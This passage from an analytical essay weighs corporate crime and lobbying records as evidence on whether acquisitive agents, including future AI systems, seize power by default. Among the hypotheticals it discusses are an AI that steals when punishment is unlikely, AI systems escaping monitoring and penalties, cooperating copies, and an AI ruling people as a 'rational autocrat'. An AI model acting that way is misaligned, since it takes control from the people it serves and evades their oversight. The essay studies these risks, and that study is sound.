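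The disclosures are also incomplete. The SEC suspected that some companies would never report what they had done. It also declined to condemn American business in general, and pointed out that the hundred or so companies in its report were a small fraction (about 1 per cent) of the more than 9,000 that filed with it. But the 9,000 included many smaller companies, and a company that sells only at home has little reason to bribe foreign officials. The Fortune 500 figure is a better guide to how companies behave when they have something to gain from an official.

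### Power gained within the law

A company can also gain power over people without breaking any law, and counts of offences don't include those cases. It can buy up rivals with the regulators' approval, become the only large employer in a town, or pay lobbyists to shape the laws it has to obey. Whether an act counts as an offence also depends on the law at the time. A properly recorded bribe to a foreign minister was not an American offence in 1976 but was a crime in 1978. Clinard and Yeager thought that antitrust law had failed to stop companies' market power from growing in many industries, and that new laws might be needed against firms that match each other's prices without any agreement.

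The most serious objection to using offences as a measure of disempowerment is that a clever agent that wanted control would prefer lawful means, which carry no penalty. A low rate of disempowering offences could therefore mean that companies rarely seek power, or that they have easier ways to get it.

Lobbying offers a partial check, because American companies have to report it. Only 10 per cent of publicly traded firms lobbied at any time from 1998 to 2006, and a firm that lobbied in one year had a 92 per cent chance of lobbying in the next (Kerr, Lincoln and Mishra, *The largest firms do the most lobbying and rarely stop once they begin*, London School of Economics, 2015, summarising their 2014 paper *The Dynamics of Firm Lobbying*).

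At that rate, a firm that starts lobbying continues for about 12 years on average. The two figures imply that about 6 per cent of firms lobbied in a typical year, if the number was steady, though it in fact rose. If the 6 per cent had been chosen at random each year, more than 40 per cent of firms would have lobbied at least once in the nine years. Political influence therefore belongs to a small and fairly fixed group, which changes much less than the groups of repeat offenders in most studies of corporate crime.

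Kerr and his colleagues attribute the persistence to barriers to entry, because a firm new to lobbying has to pay start-up costs that an established lobbyist has already paid. They tested this on a change in the law on H-1B visas, which let companies hire skilled workers from abroad. In an earlier version of the paper, Kerr, Lincoln and Mishra (2011) found that the companies that began to lobby on immigration mostly depended on these visas and already lobbied on other issues. Among companies already lobbying, the response depended on how much the issue mattered to the business, not on how much they had lobbied before.

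A lobbying operation is thus useful for many ends. A company may build one to influence a tax bill and later use it to influence immigration law, as we would expect of a means that agents with different goals all have reason to acquire. Yet nine in ten listed companies never lobbied in nine years, although almost all of them must have wanted some law changed. On its face, that counts against the idea that acquisitive agents seek political power by default.

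The finding that only about a tenth of listed companies lobby is only limited evidence of restraint. If start-up costs, rather than scruples, keep most firms out, those firms would lobby if it became cheap or the stakes rose. The firms that do lobby are mostly the largest, and so the best able to get what they want. The share that lobbies is presumably much higher among the giants in Clinard and Yeager's study, which are far larger than most listed companies. Small firms can also lobby through a trade association, which a count of individual companies would miss.

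Lobbying is also not disempowerment in itself. A legislator who hears a company's case can still vote against it, and opponents can make their own case, so an ordinary meeting with a lobbyist doesn't count as disempowerment under the plain test. The effect of lobbying builds up when the same companies lobby year after year and others can't afford to start. Kerr and colleagues argue that this persistence fundamentally changes the environment in which laws are made. Laws also define what counts as an offence, so companies with lasting influence over them can affect how lawful their own conduct looks.

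## Whether the corporate record counts against disempowerment as a default

At least two thirds of the violations that Clinard and Yeager counted took no power from anyone, and nine in ten listed companies did not lobby at all in nine years. Both facts seem to be evidence against the claim that acquisitive agents end up taking control from people. How strong that evidence is depends on exactly what the claim means.

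### Grace's argument from corporations

Grace sets out the standard case for catastrophe from advanced AI in three steps. First, superhuman AI systems will probably pursue goals. Second, those goals will probably lead to a world about as bad for humans as an empty one, because most goals give an agent a reason to control everything and nobody knows how to give a machine exactly the goals people want. Third, a set of such systems could take control of the future, either quickly, through sheer ability, or gradually, by gathering power and resources.

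Grace then substitutes corporations for the AI systems. Companies pursue goals, which is much of what makes them useful. A company whose only aim was revenue might profit at first, then use its influence to pursue revenue at society's expense. Companies can also do things that no individual can, so on this reasoning they should gain power faster than individuals. Some details, such as how engineers train AI systems, don't apply to companies, but Grace thinks the argument works without them. If the argument were sound, companies should be on course to take control of the future. Grace agrees that they cause real problems, but few people expect those problems to end human control.

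An argument that proves too much has a false step or a missing one. Grace suggests what might be missing: companies consist of humans, who can rein them in, or they are not smart enough, or they do not pursue their aims coherently enough. Any of these could explain why companies have not taken over, but anyone making the case for catastrophe from AI must then include the explanation and show that it doesn't apply to AI. Grace is therefore demanding a better argument, and she still considers existential risk from AI a reasonable concern. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, a later list from the site that published her essay, includes the same demand among its counterarguments.

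One possible answer is that companies would be dangerous too if nobody restrained them. A commenter on the LessWrong forum, responding to *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, argued that some large companies had shown they were willing to cause massive harm for profit. The commenter added that without effective government, and with markets concentrating, the decisions of a few companies could come to affect the whole world, but admitted not knowing exactly how a catastrophe would happen.

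Another reader asked what keeping a company "in check" means in practice, and whether the same methods would work on AI. The commenter answered that it means monitoring, incentives and penalties, which might work less well on AI. Multinationals already hire teams of accountants to reduce their tax bills, and an agent with spare general intelligence could put far more effort into finding loopholes. If that is right, some of companies' good behaviour depends on restraints that AI systems might escape, and a count of offences cannot show how much.

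### The argument from base rates

The rates of corporate offending support a narrower argument than Grace's, one that does not require the case for AI risk to apply to companies at all:

1. Large companies are acquisitive agents.
2. Most large companies are not known for serious, repeated offending.
3. If acquisitiveness alone made serious, repeated offending the default, most large companies would be known for it.
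4. So acquisitiveness alone does not make serious, repeated offending the default.
5. An agent that does not commit serious offences by default will not disempower people by default either.
6. So acquisitiveness alone does not make disempowerment the default.

Few people would dispute premise 1, but companies are less single-minded than it may suggest. Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an entry on a reference site about AI alignment, points out that an executive may pass up a profit for fear of personal legal trouble, and that some companies behave as though their managers were lazy. Grace uses "pseudo-agent" for anything that pushes towards a goal without taking every effective opportunity to reach it. She thinks every real agent is one to some degree, because perfect maximisation would take an impossible amount of computation. Companies do gather resources as a means to their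 ends, so the premise is true. But an agent that pursued its goal more consistently than any company might behave quite differently.

Premise 2 is true of large companies in general. About 85 per cent of the American listed companies that Simpson and her colleagues followed for 18 years never or almost never appeared in the records, and 89 per cent of the companies in Fortune's survey had no grave case in a decade. But the premise is false of large drug companies, most of which paid penalties for offences in four or more years. The words "known for" also matter, because so many offences never reach the authorities.

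Premises 3 and 5 are harder to assess, because "default" can mean several things.

### Three meanings of "default"

When people say that agents do something by default, they may mean any of the following:

- Most such agents do it under the restraints they face at present.
- Most such agents would do it if those restraints disappeared.
- Such agents have some reason to do it, whether or not they ever do.

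Suppose a chemical company could save $1 million a year by dumping waste in a river. This gives it a reason to dump the waste, whether or not it does. It might refrain only because inspectors test the water every week, in which case it would pollute without them. Or its managers might refuse to dump waste even in a country with no inspectors. The company's enforcement record would be the same in both cases.

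Companies plainly support the weak form of instrumental convergence, which claims that agents have some reason to gain resources. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow argues against Bostrom's stronger statement that existential catastrophe is the "default outcome" of creating a superintelligent machine. The argument for catastrophe concerns what agents would do without restraints, since it is about systems too capable for people to stop, whereas corporate records describe agents that people can usually stop.

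The restraints could explain all of the good behaviour. Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, imagines a superintelligent AI that wants to make paperclips and places no value on human welfare. It needs zinc that belongs to humans, which it can buy or steal. It gains most from theft if the humans do nothing about it, less from trade, and least from theft that the humans punish, so it trades as long as they can credibly threaten punishment.

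Suppose, as a variation on Thompson's game, that the humans punish a theft only with probability q. Let trade be worth 10 to the AI, unpunished theft 30 and punished theft −50. On average, theft beats trade if

30(1 − q) − 50q > 10

which is true whenever q is below 0.25. The same AI would trade honestly if one theft in three led to punishment, and steal if only one in 64 did. Someone who watched it trade under the stricter regime for a century would see a spotless record and could still be quite wrong about what it would do under the laxer one.

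Premise 3 is therefore reasonable only for behaviour under present restraints. Most large companies might have clean records today even if nearly all of them would offend as soon as inspections stopped.

### Chances, choices and detection

Even under present restraints, a rate of recorded offences combines three quantities:

recorded offences per company = chances to gain by offending × share of chances taken × share of offences detected

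The closest measure of an agent's willingness to break rules is how often it breaks them when it would benefit. Calculating this from a recorded rate requires knowing how many such opportunities there were and what share of offences were detected. Researchers have rough estimates of detection for a few kinds of offence, but the surveys don't count the opportunities. Clinard and Yeager divided violations by sales, and the Dutch study of chemical companies divided them by inspections. Sales are only a loose guide to how often companies were tempted, and the number of inspections shows how often offences could have been detected.

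The missing figure makes a very large difference. Clinard and Yeager's manufacturers had 682 serious or moderate cases in two years, or about 0.71 per company per year. The table shows what share of its chances to offend the average company would have taken at two detection rates. The first, 1 in 3, comes from the study of Arthur Andersen's clients, and the second, 1 in 64, comes from the comparison of three multinationals' internal records with public ones. Both rates come from other kinds of data and are only examples.

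| Chances to gain per company per year | Share taken if 1 in 3 offences comes to light | Share taken if 1 in 64 does |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 71% | impossible |
| 50 | 4% | 92% |
| 200 | 1% | 23% |
| 2,000 | 0.1% | 2% |

The same record fits a company that breaks the rules nearly every time it would pay and a company that resists temptation 999 times in 1,000. (The 1 in 64 rate is impossible with three chances a year because it implies about 46 offences.)

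The calculation also treats every case as a decision to offend, although many were unintended defects. Its quantities affect one another, because managers who expect to get caught take fewer opportunities to offend. Weaker detection would therefore mean more offences as well as fewer recorded ones.

Two episodes give a better idea of how companies behave when restraints are weak. Research found suspiciously lucky share option dates at 12 per cent of companies during years when hardly anyone was checking for misdating. Twenty-seven per cent of the Fortune 500 disclosed questionable or illegal payments made before American law forbade bribing foreign officials. In both cases, most companies do not appear to have taken part.

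That is real evidence of scruples, or at least of caution, but there are reasons to discount it. False option dates enriched executives at least as much as their companies. Many firms had no business with foreign governments and so no occasion to bribe them, and others presumably kept quiet about what they had paid. Some restraints also remained, since hiding a bribe from investors was already an offence. The episodes suggest that well under 100% of companies are willing to break rules when restraints are weak, at least for offences of this size. They are much weaker evidence of what companies would do if they could gain control of a country.

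### Power-seeking in decision theory

The records cannot settle what an agent with unknown goals would do, and philosophers have tried to settle it by argument. Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia whose desires are chosen at random, and asks which choices would be rational for her. He first distinguishes what would be valuable to have from what it would be rational to pursue. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his ends, but he won't try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money and would probably fail anyway. Most companies' decision not to lobby is similar.

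Gallow finds that random desires would tilt Sia's choices towards acts that leave less to chance, towards keeping her present desires, and towards acts that allow more choices later. He finds no general tilt towards gathering resources or staying alive. The tilt towards more choices can even work against survival. In one of his examples, Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette, after which she faces the same choice again if she lives. The roulette offers more possible choices, so an agent with random desires will tend to prefer it.

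He also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". A person asked to pick a number between one and a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is very unlikely to say either. Even if Sia leaned slightly towards eliminating humans, that would not make her likely to do it.

Tarsney finds more truth in the idea that agents pursue power by default. In his framework, an agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of outcomes or change their probabilities more. An all-purpose resource such as money can widen this range in every direction, in which case almost any agent would want more of it if it gave up nothing to get it. But in practice, gaining one kind of power usually means giving up another.

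Suppose there are ten possible outcomes, and an agent can either rule one out, leaving the other nine equally likely, or raise the chance of one to 25 per cent, leaving each of the others at about 8 per cent. An agent that would be happy with any outcome except one will rule out the bad one, which guarantees that it is satisfied, while the other option would leave an 8 per cent risk. An agent that would be happy with only one outcome will raise the chance of that outcome, which gives it a 25 per cent chance of success instead of 11 per cent. No single ranking of the two options by power would predict both choices. For much the same reason, a utility company with a safe income and a start-up that needs a spectacular success might disagree about which kind of influence is worth having.

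For the corporate evidence, the most important point in Tarsney's paper is that an agent's surroundings affect whether it seeks power. In a world with many rivals, much like the present one, even the strongest agent cannot hope for anything like absolute power, and seeking it is risky and closes off other good options. Tarsney thinks that the usefulness of power may predict little about behaviour in such a world. Near-absolute power would tempt most agents that had a good chance of it, unless they already expected to do very well without it or would have to give up a great deal to get it. Every company in the surveys operates in a world with many rivals. Tarsney's account would therefore lead us to expect their failure to take over, so that failure is only weak evidence against his claim about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power.

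Thorstad doubts that the mathematics shows even that much. He focuses on a 2021 theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues, which shows that under most ways of rearranging an agent's rewards among possible outcomes, keeping its options open is at least as good as closing them off. Because being shut down closes off nearly everything, they infer that most agents would resist it. Thorstad answers with "Dreamland", which an agent can never leave but where it can move between a huge number of harmless states, such as counting sheep. By the same reasoning, most agents should want to go there, and the danger would be easy to remove. If a sensible agent would see that the states in Dreamland are all much alike, then the number of options is a poor guide to its behaviour.

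Thorstad makes the point more simply with a man who meets an old lady trying to cross the street. The man could help her, or he could rob, blackmail or murder her. There are more ways to harm her than to help, but their number barely affects the chance that he will harm her. Similarly, a company may have thousands of illegal ways to make money, but that number alone does not determine what share it will use. His argument about counting is persuasive, but the example assumes that the man already has decent values, and whether AI systems will have them is a large part of the disagreement.

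Sharadin (2024) goes further than Thorstad. He considers two accounts of what it means for something to "promote" a goal. He argues that neither can support the alarming conclusions, and that instrumental convergence therefore gives us no reason to be scared.

On the other side, *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that the human ability to override an agent is a disadvantage to that agent whatever its goal. The paper derives this from premises about the agent's persistence, without assuming that goals are drawn at random, and so tries to avoid Gallow's objection that the results depend on how one specifies the draw. It concedes that the size of the disadvantage is an open question. Similarly, a regulator's power to close a company's factory is a disadvantage to the company whatever it makes. Yet most companies put up with regulators, presumably because fighting them would leave the companies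 worse off. Showing that an agent has such a disadvantage therefore doesn't establish whether it will try to remove it.

These arguments support the claim that agents have some reason to seek power, but none of them establishes how most agents would behave without restraints. Gallow ends by calling for careful empirical work on what AI systems want. The corporate record is empirical, but it concerns corporations, which differ from AI systems and act in different circumstances.

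### What companies lack, and what governments have done

The most direct reply to Grace is that companies have no clear way to become more powerful than humanity. Each employs a small fraction of the world's people, who only partly share its aims and spend much of their time trying to coordinate with one another. AI systems may not face the same limits. If developers keep building more capable systems, the fact that one generation did not take over is weak evidence that a later one won't.

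This is a good answer to Grace's demand for an explanation, but it assumes that the power needed to take over stays fixed while AI improves. Modern weapons make a soldier far more dangerous than he was a thousand years ago, but he still cannot conquer a country alone, because everyone else's weapons improved too. People may likewise get better at controlling AI systems, and may use some to watch others. Whether that works depends partly on the speed of progress and on whether AI systems cooperate with one another against the people they are supposed to serve.

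Arbital's entry adds that the pressure on companies falls on individuals. If a company had a rival's chief executive murdered, the company might gain, but the people who arranged the murder would face prison and receive only part of the benefit. A company also operates among governments, the public and other companies of the same size, all made up of people who think about as fast as its own staff. By contrast, a paperclip maximiser, an imagined AI whose only goal is to make paperclips, could run many perfectly cooperative copies of itself and think too fast for anyone to respond. The entry therefore rightly rejects the inference that superintelligences would be tolerable because companies are, though its AI is an extreme case and a real system might share more of a company's weaknesses.

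The corporate record bears on premise 5, that an agent which does not commit serious offences by default will not disempower people by default. The premise is plausible for an agent that refrains because it cares about people, but it fails for one that refrains because it expects no net gain from offences, since it might gain an enormous amount from controlling everything. It also fails for an agent that gains power lawfully, by buying up its rivals or writing the rules.

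Another reply is that governments make a better comparison than companies. The governments of the United States and China are far more powerful than any firm, and it is natural to look for the worst risks among the most powerful organisations. Governments have built nuclear arsenals that could devastate humanity, and have apparently come close to using them several times. Some have seized enormous power over their own people, with terrible results.

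Instrumental convergence is a thesis about agents with different final goals, so governments are relevant evidence about acquisitiveness even though they pursue security, ideology or their citizens' welfare as well as resources. Kingdoms, theocracies, democracies and communist states have all raised taxes, kept armies and policed their subjects, much as the thesis would predict. Many have also accepted limits on their own power, such as courts and elections. No government has ruled everyone or lasted for ever. Their record is much more worrying than the corporate one, but it doesn't show that such agents usually end up with total control.

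Companies also seem so harmless partly because governments restrain them. Some company might well keep its own nuclear weapons if it could, but no major government would let it. If a company threatened to rival the state, the state would probably break it up. The corporate record covers companies under this supervision, but an AI system more capable than any government would not be subject to it.

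### When a minority is enough

The argument from base rates is about most companies, but a majority of well-behaved agents may not be enough to keep people safe. About 8 per cent of Clinard and Yeager's manufacturers were heavy offenders, with ten or more actions each. Suppose that each of n agents independently has an 8 per cent chance of being a bad one. The chance that at least one of them is bad is

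1 − 0.92^n

| Number of agents | At least one bad, if independent | At least one bad, if all are copies of one model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 8% |
| 10 | 57% | 8% |
| 50 | 98% | 8% |

The 8 per cent figure is only an illustration. Much of the heavy offending came from companies that were simply large or closely regulated, and having ten enforcement actions is far less extreme than trying to take over the world.

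The last column is different because copies of one AI model share a disposition, so either all of them are bad or none is. Among fifty agents, the average number of bad ones is four whether the agents are independent or copies. But fifty independent agents will nearly always include a few bad ones, while fifty copies will usually include none and occasionally all be bad. The chance that ten agents are all bad is about one in 93 billion if they are independent and 8 per cent if they are copies.

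Which is worse depends on whether good agents can restrain bad ones. Among companies they often can, since rivals complain to regulators and employees talk to the press. Four bad agents among fifty might then be a nuisance rather than a catastrophe. Fifty bad copies would have no good copies to stop them, and would find it easier to cooperate than fifty companies would. But a developer who learned one copy's disposition would know the disposition of them all, while a regulator has to judge each company separately.

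Real AI systems fall somewhere in between. Fifty agents might consist of ten copies each of five models. If the models are independent, the chance that at least one is bad is 34 per cent. But if different developers train their models in similar ways, the models may share flaws, and then they would not be fully independent.

A bad agent must also be capable of taking control. If only one bad agent in a hundred could do so, the chance that at least one of fifty independent agents would take control would fall from 98 per cent to about 4 per cent. With a thousand agents, it would rise to about 55 per cent. The share of companies able to take control has been close to zero, which explains why they have not done so, whether or not they are scrupulous. Tarsney says that a 50/50 chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be more than enough to worry about, so even proof that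 most such agents are harmless would not remove the concern.

### The optimistic and the worried reading

Premises 1 and 2 hold, though the drug industry is an exception to the second. Premise 3, and therefore the conclusion in step 4, holds only for agents under the restraints that large companies face. Premise 5 fails, so the argument supports no conclusion about disempowerment. It shows only that wanting resources does not by itself make serious, repeated, recorded offending normal for agents that other agents can punish.

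This record gives an optimist considerable support. The restraints on companies are weak, since the authorities miss much of what companies do, fines are often small relative to revenue, and prosecutors routinely settle. Yet most large companies, despite strong reasons to want more money, have no grave offence on record in a typical decade, and most apparently stayed out of the bribery and backdating scandals when detection was at its weakest. If such weak restraints are enough, the restraints on AI would not need to be perfect either. People also have some influence over an AI system's values, because they train it.

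Thompson's model supplies the economic half of this case because it doesn't rely on scruples. Even an AI too strong to punish might moderate its demands if people could move to a rival AI, since it couldn't take anything from those who left. If people had nowhere to go, a patient AI would still have a reason to keep them productive. If it had no long-term interest in them, they could refuse to produce more than they needed to live on until it paid in advance. The worst outcome therefore requires an AI that people can neither punish nor escape, and that is also impatient.

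Law could help too. *How to Count AIs* (2026) discusses the A-corp, a legal entity through which AI agents could hold their own resources. Agents that want resources would then gather them where courts could see them, and could confiscate them if the agents misbehaved. The paper grants that a hostile AI might use an A-corp to gather what it needed before turning on people, but argues that without one it would look for resources in less visible ways. Visibility has been useful for companies, at least, since much of what is known about their offences comes from records that the law makes them keep.

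The worried reading starts from the same model. When people cannot leave, Thompson's AI rules as a "rational autocrat" that takes some of what they produce and lets them keep the rest. Humanity survives, but people are fully disempowered because they can no longer decide, refuse or resist. An agent that is neither cruel nor impatient can therefore respond to incentives exactly as the optimist hopes and still end human control, if it is strong enough that nobody can punish it or leave.

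On this reading, companies behave tolerably because inspectors, rivals, employees and governments can punish them for behaving badly, so their record is reassuring only about agents under such restraints. The worry about AI is that a sufficiently capable system would face none of them. The record also could not include a company that had escaped every restraint, because nobody would have had the power to open a case against it. The worry holds even if most AI systems would not seize control given the chance, since one widely copied model with the wrong disposition and a realistic chance of success would be enough.
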